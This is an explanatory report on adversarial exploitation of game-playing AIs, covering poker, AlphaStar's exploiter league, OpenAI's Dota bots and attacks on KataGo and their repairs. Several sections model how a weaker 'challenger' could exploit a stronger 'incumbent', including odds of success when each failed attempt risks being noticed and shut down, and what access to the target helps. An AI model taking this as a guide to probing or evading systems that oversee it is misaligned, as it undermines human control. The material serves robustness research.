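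These poker programs were good by any ordinary standard, and a player who folds every hand loses to everyone. Yet against their worst-case opponents, the programs did much worse than if they had folded every hand. Head-to-head results were again a poor guide to how exploitable a program was. Act1, which placed third, was the least exploitable of the four, although second-placed Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

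The attacker's winnings also depended heavily on its strategy. It won 763 thousandths from Slumbot when it considered its full range of bets from the start of each hand, and 3,763 when it only checked or called until the third round of betting.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that kept every distinction between hands but used only two bet sizes. Within that simplified game, a true best response could win only 90 thousandths per hand from it. When the attacker could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403 thousandths per hand. The program was close to equilibrium in the game its designers had solved, but an opponent in the full game could bet amounts that the solution didn't cover.

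Later methods use neural networks to avoid much of this simplification. Murgoci and colleagues list Deep CFR, DREAM and ReBeL as examples that aim for low exploitability. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, also tries to learn an equilibrium instead of the best reply to recent opponents. Stratego and no-limit poker are both far too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly, and a good record against people or other programs doesn't show that a system is hard to exploit.

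Exploitability, even when calculated exactly, doesn't measure how hard a flaw is to find. Timbers and colleagues compared two players in a tiny poker game, one that always folds and one trained for only seven iterations of a regret-minimising method. Their exploitabilities were almost equal, at 1 and 1.01. But the attacker had more trouble learning to beat the second player, whose mistakes were scattered through a more complicated policy.

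## What did AlphaStar's exploiter agents and OpenAI Five's public games show?

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. They play in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind trained a StarCraft program, AlphaStar, partly against exploiter agents, whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in the other agents. Unlike KataGo, those other agents could learn from their defeats. In the same year OpenAI, another AI company, invited the public to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2.

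### How AlphaStar's league worked

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. This network already played better than 84% of ranked human players. Every agent in the league started as a copy of it and improved by playing other agents. The team regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as extra opponents, and had almost 900 after 44 days.

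Twelve agents were learning at any time. Each of StarCraft's three races (the sides a player can choose, each with its own units) had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. The main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, while the league exploiters looked for strategies that no frozen copy in the league could beat.

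A main agent spent 35% of its games on ordinary self-play and 50% on frozen copies from the whole league. The other 15% went to past main exploiters and to old main agents that it could no longer beat. When main agent A needed a frozen opponent, the chance of drawing opponent B was proportional to

(1 − A's win rate against B)^p

where p is a positive constant that sets how strongly the draw favours hard opponents. If p is 1, an opponent that A beats 20% of the time comes up eight times as often as one that A beats 90% of the time, and an opponent that A always beats never comes up. With a uniform draw from hundreds of copies, A could ignore one rare exploiter and barely lower its average. The weighted draw makes A keep playing that exploiter until it stops losing, so it trains worst-case strength more than average-case strength.

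A new main exploiter, trained only to imitate people, would probably lose nearly every game against a main agent that had trained for weeks. When it was winning less than 20% of its games, it trained against older copies of the main agents, mostly those close to its level. Wang and colleagues later used a similar progression against KataGo.

Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or trained for four billion steps without doing so, the team saved a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to the original imitator. League exploiters had a 25% chance of a reset once they beat every player in the league more than 70% of the time or trained for two billion steps. Main agents were never reset.

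Vinyals and colleagues report that each agent's training hardware processed about 50,000 steps a second. At that speed, a main exploiter's limit of four billion steps gave it about 22 hours to find a weakness in agents that trained for up to 44 days on the same hardware. The 70% win rate was only a target, because an exploiter that reached the limit joined the league whatever its record.

A day of training was enough only because the exploiters began with skills copied from people. In the team's smaller experiments, agents trained without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the standard version. Exploiters made up nine of the league's twelve learning agents, so about three quarters of its training hardware was used to look for weaknesses.

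### What the exploiters changed

To measure what the exploiters contributed, the team trained smaller leagues on one map, with one race:

| Agents in the league | Main agents' rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters added as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is a whole league's expected result against another league when each side plays its best mix of agents. A league scores badly if its rival has agents that exploit it and it has none that counter them well.

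Exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 284 points. On the paper's scale, a lead of that size means winning about 67% of games. It would mean about 84% on the usual Elo scale, because the paper's formula uses powers of e instead of powers of 10. The change in the last column is much larger, which suggests that exploiters improved worst-case strength more than average-case strength. Some of both gains may come from extra computation, since a league with exploiters trains more agents.

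A separate comparison, without exploiters, shows that an agent's rating reveals little about its weaknesses. Agents trained by plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 of agents that also played their past versions. But the plain self-play agents had forgotten how to beat some of their past versions. Their win rate against whichever past version gave them the most trouble averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the other agents.

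The full league also contained about three million rock-paper-scissors loops with at least one exploiter, counting only loops in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 loops consisted entirely of main agents. Some of this difference arose because exploiters outnumbered main agents. If exploiters made up three quarters of the saved copies, groups of three with at least one exploiter would be about 60 times as common as groups without one, but loops with an exploiter were about 15,000 times as common as loops without one. Exploiters were specialists that beat some agents and lost to others, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

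The main exploiters did worse as training went on, and the main agents beat a growing share of 17 test strategies the team had kept out of the league. Vinyals and colleagues take both as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

So the league supports both sides of the argument about challengers. Weak specialists could find flaws in much stronger agents within a day, but the stronger agents then trained on those defeats and became harder to beat. An incumbent could run a league like this privately, using exact copies of itself as targets. A challenger would then have to find a flaw that the incumbent's exploiters had missed, probably with less computation and worse access to the incumbent.

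### AlphaStar against professionals

AlphaStar's first public results came before the 44-day league. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that an early version had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. The matches took place in December 2018, and DeepMind showed them the following January. TLO was not playing his usual race. AlphaStar could also see everything visible to its units across the whole map at once, while a person has to move a camera.

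The professionals also had little chance to learn AlphaStar's habits, because a player who noticed a flaw in one game would face a different agent in the next. According to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019), David Silver, one of the project's leaders, said at the event that the team had picked the five least exploitable agents from the league.

MaNa then played one live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera, and won. Synced describes how he used some of his units to distract AlphaStar's army and lure it back. The agent did not adjust during the game and responded to the lure repeatedly, so its economy suffered while MaNa built up an advantage.

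DeepMind had trained this camera-based prototype for only seven days, though the company's internal ratings put it above 7,000, almost level with the version that had won every game. MaNa had found a specific weakness, but he was also one of the best players in the world, so his one win is poor evidence about what a weak challenger can do.

The finished AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, later in 2019. The final agents won 61 of their 90 games and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. Their ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. Roughly 60 people were still rated above its best race and 200 above its worst. TLO's rating was about 6,336.

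AlphaStar's ladder games can't show whether people could have learned to exploit it, because opponents did not know when they were playing it. The team stopped one round of testing early because players had started to identify it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

### The 2017 Dota bot

Dota 2 is normally played by two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, and the teams try to destroy a structure in each other's base. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy's buildings, and towers defend the route. OpenAI's first Dota bot played one-on-one, and in August 2017 it beat several leading professionals, including one who lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable.

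OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, Dota's world championship, and let visitors try to beat it by any means. Visitors played more than 1,000 games. Dot Esports reports that by the end of the day, non-professionals had won all 50 prizes OpenAI offered for beating it.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) sorts the methods that beat its bot into three groups. The oddest was to attract the bot's creeps just as they appeared and get them to chase the player. After several rounds of this, dozens of creeps were following the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell. Like the ring attack in Go, this put the bot in a situation that self-play had not prepared it for.

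Other visitors bought two items that made their hero faster than the bot's at the start, then used that speed to kill it early. They still had to turn this lead into a second kill. A few very good players hit the bot with a run of difficult attacks in the opening minutes. These attacks look like skill, so not all of the visitors' wins were exploits.

OpenAI had already fixed one such weakness earlier that week. On the Monday, a professional known as Pajkatt won a game by buying a healing item unusually early, baiting the bot into a fight and then recovering. OpenAI added that purchase to the options used in training, and the bot learned to deal with it through further self-play. The company expected that it could fix the weaknesses the visitors had found in a similar way, but such a fix works only against tactics that somebody has already found.

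### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI Five played the full five-a-side game, though with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items. It trained without exploiter agents, playing 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) then opened it to the public for four days in an event called Arena to find out how far people could exploit it or otherwise beat it reliably.

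*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 (99.4%) and losing 42. But human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games Five won, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without those games, Five won 4,075 and lost 42, so people won about 1% of the games they finished.

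Only 29 teams won at all. One of them won ten games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The other 28 teams therefore shared 32 wins, which means that at least 24 of them won exactly once. (Press reports disagree about which other teams won several games in a row. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) counts three more with three straight wins, which is too many to fit the paper's totals.)

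The ten-win team had clearly found some reliable advantage. At the average success rate of 1%, ten wins would take about a thousand finished games, too many to play in four days. GamesBeat does not explain how the team did it. The team may have discovered a flaw, or it may have been very good at Dota.

Most of what is known about the winners suggests they won through skill. ONE Esports reports that Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, got the first human win after 459 games, more than six hours into the event. GamesBeat reports that the 115 players who won at least one competitive game had an average rating of 6,500, and that 63% of them held Immortal, Dota's highest rank. If an easy exploit had spread through the community, many more ordinary players should have been winning by the last day.

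Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that players had worked together to catalogue Five's weaknesses, but that nobody had found the sort of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. GamesBeat reports that people spent an average of two and a half hours playing against Five, and that one person spent nearly 30 hours.

Arena is good evidence that Five had no weakness people could easily find and exploit in four days, but much weaker evidence that it had no serious weakness at all. By GamesBeat's account, all of Five's games against people came to 10.7 years of play, about as much as its training generated every 12 minutes. Nobody at Arena had anything like the long automated search that produced KataGo's adversary.

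OpenAI produced one opponent that reliably beat Five. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch with about a fifth of the computation, and it won more than 98% of its games against the original. The second agent was a better Dota player and benefited from what the team had learned while building Five. A challenger with fewer resources can sometimes win this way without an exploit.

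### What later leagues have achieved

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports experiments in the fighting game Street Fighter that directly test whether league training leaves an agent hard to exploit. Ding compared five ways of training two-player agents, including a league modelled on AlphaStar's. For each method, Ding froze the highest-rated agents and trained a new exploiter against them until the exploiter stopped improving.

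The exploiters won 94% of their games against the league agents and 99% against agents that had trained only against the game's built-in computer opponent. An unexploitable agent would have held them to about 50%, so league training did very little to make agents harder to exploit.

League training made the agents much better on average but gave them almost no protection against exploiters. Among agents playing on the left side of the screen, the best from the league had a rating of 1,682, while the best from simple training against a single learning opponent had 1,082. Exploiters won 96% of games against the simpler agents on the left and 91% against those on the right, about the same as against the league agents.

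People could also beat the agents without a trained exploiter. Ding found that the agents could defend against some human attacks, but that crouching defensively and kicking low at the right moment still beat them "rather consistently".

These results look much worse for leagues than AlphaStar's did, partly because the test was harsher. DeepMind's comparison used agents that already existed in its leagues, whereas each of Ding's exploiters could train against one frozen policy for as long as it kept improving. Ding's league was also tiny compared with AlphaStar's. It ran on a single server, and its best right-side agent was rated slightly below the game's toughest built-in opponent. A league on AlphaStar's scale might leave fewer exploitable weaknesses, but nobody can infer that from its agents' ratings.

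Pokémon battles give a similar result. *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained an exploiter against the top-rated agent from each of four versions of its test. Each exploiter started as an agent that imitated people. After three million training steps, every exploiter was winning about 100% of its games.

Training against a varied league can help an agent without making it safe from a dedicated attacker. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes racing agents that trained against their own past versions in 75% of races and against a pool of 20 other policies in the rest. The pool exposed the agents to situations that self-play did not produce. But its members were fixed in advance, so none had trained to beat the learning agent.

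Developers also have to decide what they want a league to produce. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports 1.33 million test games of Exploding Kittens, a card game with a lot of luck. The agent with the most total wins was not the one that beat the most opponents. Some training methods produced agents that beat weak opponents by wide margins, while others produced agents that narrowly beat everyone. A developer using only total wins could pick an agent that regularly loses to one particular rival.

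The Pokémon researchers also tested their best agent against people. It won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. However, *VGC-Bench* reports that strong players can adapt and beat the agent after enough games. It was hardest to beat when its opponents did not yet know how it played, and AlphaStar's anonymous opponents were in the same position.

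## What access to its target does an exploiter need?

AlphaStar's anonymous opponents had almost no chance to study it, while the adversary that beat KataGo had ample opportunity to study its target. KataGo stayed frozen, the adversary could run KataGo's network on any board position, and losing a training game used only a little computing time. A challenger facing an incumbent might have none of these advantages.

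### A target that stays the same

The ring adversary finished its training against what was then the strongest KataGo network. Wang and colleagues also tested it against older networks from KataGo's published history. The adversary did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but poorly against a much earlier one.

The passing adversary became even more specialised. For much of its training, it beat both the strongest network and the quarter-way network more than 90% of the time. By the end, it won nearly every game against the strongest network but only about 22% against the quarter-way one. The quarter-way network was the weaker Go player, so the adversary had evidently learned to exploit the habits of one particular opponent.

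A challenger would more likely need an attack developed on an old version of its target to work on a newer one. Whether it works depends on what the newer version has learned since. The ring adversary won all 50 games against a newer, larger KataGo network, released in December 2022, that used 200 visits a move. KataGo's developers then started a tiny fraction of its self-play games from ring positions. The same adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against a May 2023 network when KataGo didn't search, and none of 400 when it did.

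Ordinary training had not removed the flaw, but a little training aimed at it stopped the existing attack. Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary to win again, but it then won only 56% of its games against the original KataGo, down from 97% before the retraining.

An exploit therefore works only if the target keeps the flaw from when the attacker studies it until the attacker strikes. An incumbent that doesn't know about a flaw may keep it for years. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests updating the victim while an adversary is still learning to beat it, so that attackers never have a frozen target, but it does not test this defence.

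### Unlimited queries

Wang and colleagues' attacker had gray-box access to KataGo, meaning it could query the network freely but couldn't read its weights. In practice, anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access.

The adversary used this access to predict KataGo's replies and to train against it. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*, citing the Financial Times, puts the training at more than a million games.

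The team tested the attack without this access by running the ring adversary unchanged against programs it had never played, which is called zero-shot transfer. The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It also won 2.5% of its games against the team's later transformer-based program, according to the project's page *Vision transformer*. However, that program used only 512 visits a move, and it needs about 32,000 to play at the level of top professionals.

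These win rates are low, but far too high for such a bad Go player. In the forum thread *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers behind the attack points out that someone who won 3.5% of their games against the world's top-ranked player would be among the 250 best players in the world. The researcher, who calls himself a weak amateur, had beaten the adversary.

The flaw was also more widespread than the win rates suggest. In the same thread, David Wu reports that when he tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on ring positions, all three misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did. The adversary was handicapped in the matches behind those win rates because it still predicted its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo. Wu thinks it mattered more that the adversary had never trained against them. The result against the transformer program supports this. After further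 training against that program, the adversary won 78% of their games, even when the program used 65,536 visits a move.

It is hard to predict which attacks will transfer. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes two versions of KataGo that were trained separately to resist ring attacks. Of two adversaries trained against the first version, one won 36% of its games against the second at 4,096 visits, while the other won only 4%, although the second was using just 256 visits. A third adversary, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones at a bad moment, won no games against the other programs tested, even at four visits.

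### Why the idea travelled better than the policy

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, had much more success with the ring exploit against other programs. He studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help. *Human games* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program on the KGS online server. He captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a top professional to beat practically anyone.

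Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The trained adversary had won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, though the program was using up to 40,000 visits in those games. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat FineArt and Sai, two more strong programs. According to TechSpot, Pelrine said the method was "not completely trivial" but "not super-difficult" to learn.

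Pelrine followed the adversary's plan, but a person can adjust each step to what the opponent does. The adversary had learned moves that suited KataGo's replies, and it had little ordinary Go skill to rely on when Leela Zero replied differently. Pelrine, who was one level below the top amateur rank, had plenty of that skill.

Wu gives another reason in the forum thread *Beyond the Board*. There are a huge number of different fights over rings, which vary in things like the size of the ring, whether it has an eye, and how many liberties each group has. Self-play leaves flaws in how a program handles many of them. An adversary settles on one or two that work and gains little by finding the rest. Another program may handle those well but misjudge many others, which a player who understands the general idea can try.

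But Pelrine's wins still depended on queries to KataGo, which the adversary had made for him. People had used KataGo for years without discovering that they could beat it this way, and the adversary needed a huge number of automated games to find the exploit. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could find an exploit on an open-source system and then use it against a closed one.

### The price of a failed attempt

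The attackers in the Go experiments faced no penalty for failing, and they failed often. The ring adversary trained for a long time before it could beat KataGo with search. Pelrine also needed repeated attempts. When he tried to copy an adversary that had beaten a version of KataGo trained to resist rings, he took more than 20 attempts to win one game. He managed to copy a different ring attack on his third attempt.

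Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. If failures are free, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the adversary's 6.1% success rate against Leela Zero, 20 free attempts give about a 72% chance of winning at least once.

Now suppose each failure has a probability d of ending the campaign, perhaps because the incumbent notices the attempt and shuts the challenger down. Let S be the challenger's overall chance of success if nothing else limits the number of attempts. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails without ending the campaign and the challenger is back where it started. So

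S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

which rearranges to

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 6.1% and d is 20%, the challenger's overall chance of success, S, is about 25%. Each attempt has a 6.1% chance of ending the campaign in success and an 18.8% chance of ending it in defeat, so defeat is about three times as likely. The campaign lasts four attempts on average. S would be about 57% if d were 5%, and 6.1% if every failure were final.

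This calculation treats attempts as independent, which may overstate the challenger's chances. An incumbent might be immune to a particular attack, and then repeating it would not help. Some programs, for example, seem to be immune to the attack that tricks KataGo into giving away stones. But a challenger might also learn from its failures, as Pelrine did. Later attempts would then be more likely to succeed, unless the incumbent was learning too.

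### What a challenger might have to work with

An exact copy of the current incumbent would be the most useful access. The challenger could keep the copy frozen, query it without limit and fail against it in private. Against the transformer program, the adversary won 2.5% of its games without practice and 78% after practising on a copy. If each failure has a 20% chance of ending the campaign, those rates give about an 11% and a 95% chance of winning before it ends. The real gap is probably larger, because the transformer program was searching far less when it played the unpractised adversary. An incumbent would have good reason to guard its weights, so a challenger would probably have less access than this.

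**An older copy** of the target could be nearly as good as the current one or almost useless. The ring attack won 50 straight games against a newer KataGo, which shows that a flaw can survive an upgrade. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports nine rounds of alternately training KataGo to resist an adversary and training the adversary to win again. New adversaries usually beat older versions of KataGo, while old adversaries mostly lost to newer versions that searched even a little. A challenger that practised on an older copy would be in the old adversaries' position if the incumbent had already found the same flaw and trained against it. If the incumbent had never found the flaw, the ring attack's wins would be the better guide.

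Several older copies of the target may be more useful than one, but the evidence is mixed. Some of the adversaries that still beat KataGo when it searched more had trained against a series of its intermediate versions before the final one. However, one adversary succeeded without such a series, and the team thinks the amount of training may also explain the difference.

A challenger that knew **how the incumbent was trained** could build a stand-in and look for flaws in that. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* names self-play as a likely cause of the ring flaw, since changing the type of network didn't remove it. The adversary that was retrained against the transformer program also did very well against a conventional network that the team had trained by self-play for comparison.

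Other weaknesses recur in the same way. The professional Ryan Li beat the transformer program in a game that opened with the "flying dagger", a corner sequence that Shin Jin-seo later used against KataGo. The program misplayed it, as early versions of KataGo had. KataGo's developers had corrected the problem by adding positions from the sequence to its training, but the transformer program's training didn't include them. Li lost a rematch after agreeing to avoid the sequence.

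So a challenger could use a stand-in to learn where to look for weaknesses, but an attack perfected on the stand-in might work only a few percent of the time against the real incumbent. The challenger would do better if it could adapt the underlying idea, as Pelrine did. A challenger trained in the same way as the incumbent might also share its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues suspect that the ring adversary lost some games because it misjudged rings itself.

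**Public outputs** would probably be of little use to a challenger that could only watch its target. The game records Pelrine studied were useful because they showed KataGo losing to the exploit. Records of its ordinary games would rarely have shown a vulnerable ring of stones.

An exploiter learns much more from a target's outputs when it can choose the inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) describes an early experiment by Papernot and colleagues, who queried a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) and saw only the category assigned to each input. They trained a substitute on those answers and designed inputs to mislead it. The original classifier also misclassified more than 84% of those inputs.

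An incumbent could make this harder by limiting queries. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tested attacks that alter a text so that a classifier mislabels it. The success rate of existing attacks dropped to nearly zero as the number of queries allowed fell from 20 to one. The paper's method, which needs no queries to the target, did better. But displacing an incumbent would probably require a long series of mistakes, rather than the single wrong answer needed to fool a classifier.

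A simulation of the incumbent would let a challenger practise without risking detection, but its value would depend on its accuracy. When KataGo used a little search, the passing adversary did much better if it simulated that search exactly instead of simulating only the network's immediate choices. A challenger with much less computing power might not be able to run an exact simulation. A simulation based on the incumbent's normal behaviour would probably be least accurate in the rare situations where an exploit is most likely to work. It might also contain flaws that the incumbent doesn't have, and the challenger might discover this only when the real attack failed.

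## Can the stronger side close its holes?

An incumbent that suspects it has a flaw can look for it and try to remove it through training. The best evidence of how well this works comes from Go. KataGo's developers have been working to repair the ring flaw since December 2022, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tests their repair and two others.

Go should be an easy game in which to defend a program against exploits. An attacker can only make legal moves, the program already plays far better than any human, and it has no goal besides winning that might compete with safe play. People can also explain to a novice how to stop the ring attack, which is to capture the group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. The paper therefore sets two standards for a robust program. It shouldn't lose through blunders that an ordinary human player would avoid, and training an adversary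 that reliably beats it should take a lot of compute.

### Teaching KataGo about rings

At first, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. As online players kept finding other kinds of ring, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary had won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, but its win rate fell to zero against the repaired program.

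Retraining the adversary made the attack work again, with a win rate of up to 92%. Against a KataGo network from May 2023, a retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. A December 2023 network had more than twice as much training on ring positions, yet another retrained adversary won 65% of games against it, also at 4,096 visits. That adversary had trained for longer, so KataGo's extra training may still have made attacks harder. The adversary's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

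The repaired KataGo seemed to detect some of the danger in the attack that Pelrine found so hard to copy by hand. The project's page *Positional adversarial training* describes how he finally won. In his failed games, KataGo had saved its ring in time, so he made his last preparatory move also threaten a valuable group of stones attached to the ring. KataGo avoided the reply that would have lost the ring at once, but it let him take the group. It could still have saved the ring on its next move, but it played elsewhere.

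The team also found a flaw that didn't involve rings. They took an early copy of the original adversary, from before it had learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The result, which they call the gift attack, won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, even though the network is superhuman from about 64 visits.

The gift attack depends on a rule against recreating an earlier board position. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to set up a capture of one stone in return. But that recapture would repeat an earlier position, so it is illegal, and the adversary gains time to rescue a group that should have died. In one game on the project's page, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 344 it gave away two stones, which let the adversary revive a dead group. It made the same mistake on the other side of the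 board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. David Wu later found that older networks misjudge these positions too. The flaw therefore probably predates the repair, which didn't remove it because nobody had known to address it.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the retrained ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. The team then trained another ring adversary, which builds larger rings. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and it was still improving when they stopped training it. Pelrine found this attack much easier to copy, and used it to beat the December network at 4,096 visits.

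### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to wait for someone to show them each attack. The research team tried to automate the process by alternately training KataGo and its adversary over nine rounds. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

Every version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, but they rarely reached 100%, which is odd given how badly these adversaries play.

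The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their targets once KataGo used even 16 visits, which made the defence look effective. But these adversaries had probably become stuck on poor versions of the attack. The team trained the ninth adversary for longer, and it beat all nine versions of KataGo, including the ones that had looked safe. It won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. An incumbent testing itself this way could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was secure because its own attackers had stopped making progress.

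The team also tested the final version against an attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds. They again started from the early copy that didn't build rings. It still learned a ring attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

This adversary gets KataGo to link parts of its ring with "bamboo joints", each made of two pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally a safe connection, because if the opponent plays on one point in the gap, the owner can connect by playing on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects it, as it usually should, and loses the entire ring on the next move. It could have captured one of many exposed enemy stones instead.

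More search protected KataGo well against this attack, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. A second new adversary, trained from the finished ring attacker, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Nine rounds of training plus a lot of search was therefore a fairly good defence against these two adversaries, but the ninth-round adversary's attack still worked at 65,536 visits, even though it had trained against the final KataGo only up to 512. Nobody yet knows how to predict which attacks will keep working when KataGo searches more.

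The defence made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With both sides using 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defended version, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Some of that loss may come from shortcuts in the team's training, which used a single set of rules and switched off several of KataGo's usual methods. Still, an incumbent with rivals of nearly equal strength might hesitate to give up that much strength to guard against an attack it has never seen.

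### Changing the network

The third defence was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate any two parts of the board in a single step. If the ring flaw came from processing the board locally, this should have helped.

KataGo's history already gave some reason to doubt that explanation. Wu told Go Magic that one of his first improvements to the AlphaZero design was to let KataGo's network combine information from the whole board within one layer. KataGo became much stronger, but it still misjudged rings.

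The team trained its transformer program from scratch by self-play, but a retrained ring adversary still beat it in most games. The program misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards, where distance is very unlikely to be the problem. It was weaker than KataGo and had far less training, so these results don't show that every transformer would fail.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers, and the resulting network did better against the original attack. They took 24 positions in which a ring had already formed and let the original adversary play on from each one 30 times. The adversary won about 70% of games against an ordinary convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and the other defences had also looked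 good until someone trained new adversaries against them.

Self-play can't be the whole explanation for the flaw. Both networks in their experiment learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional one still usually lost. Rings that matter are rare in human games too, so a network trained on either kind of game sees few examples.

### Known attacks and whole classes of attack

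The table sets out the adversaries' win rates at each stage, with KataGo's or the transformer program's visits in brackets.

| Defence | Old attack, before | Old attack, after | New or retrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training, tested on the December 2023 network | 97% (4,096) | 0% | Ring: 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536). Gift: 91% (512) |
| Positions from those two attacks added, tested on the May 2024 network | Ring: 65% (4,096). Gift: 91% (512) | Ring: 3% (4,096). Gift: 0% (512) | Larger ring: 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
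| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 97% (4,096) | A few percent at most, with search | Ninth adversary: 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536). Fresh adversary: 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Transformer network | 97% (4,096), against KataGo | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Defending against a known attack works, and it takes much less computation than finding the attack. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. An incumbent with plenty of computing power could run many more rounds than the research team did, and the team thinks a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

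But nobody had managed to defend against ring attacks as a class. Nearly all the attacks that worked well were rings of some kind, and a human player would barely notice the differences between them. The group inside the ring might be large or tiny, or the two sides might keep recapturing single stones there. KataGo had to learn to counter each kind more or less separately, although an amateur who knew how to beat one could beat the rest in the same way.

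Wu's account in Go Magic helps to explain why. KataGo seems to rely on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. One is that an eye is usually false, and won't save the group, if the opponent holds two of the four points diagonal to it. But in a group that loops back on itself, two eyes that look false can both be real. Fights over rings also vary in too many ways to list, so training on examples can cover most of them and still miss one, which is all an attacker needs.

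Attacks became harder to find and less reliable after the repairs. The adversary that won 65% against the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that the repairs had left it fewer options. At 65,536 visits, the best attackers won about half their games against the repaired convolutional networks, while the original adversary had won 82% against the unrepaired KataGo at a million visits. That is a large reduction for a challenger with one chance, but losing half the games to opponents that play ordinary Go so poorly is still a bad result for an incumbent.

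### Repairs during the contest

All these defences produced a fixed program, which the attackers could study for as long as they liked. The poker program Libratus instead repaired itself during a match. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. Its creators, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describe the method in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018).

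Like the poker programs that Lisý and Bowling attacked, Libratus started with a solution to a simplified game that allowed only certain bet sizes. The professionals spent their days looking for other bet sizes that it handled badly. Each night, the program picked out bets that they had used often and that lay far from any it had already solved. It calculated how to respond to them and added the answers to its strategy. By probing for holes, the professionals were telling Libratus which ones to fill. (It also recalculated its play in the later stages of each hand, so the overnight repairs were not the only reason it won.)

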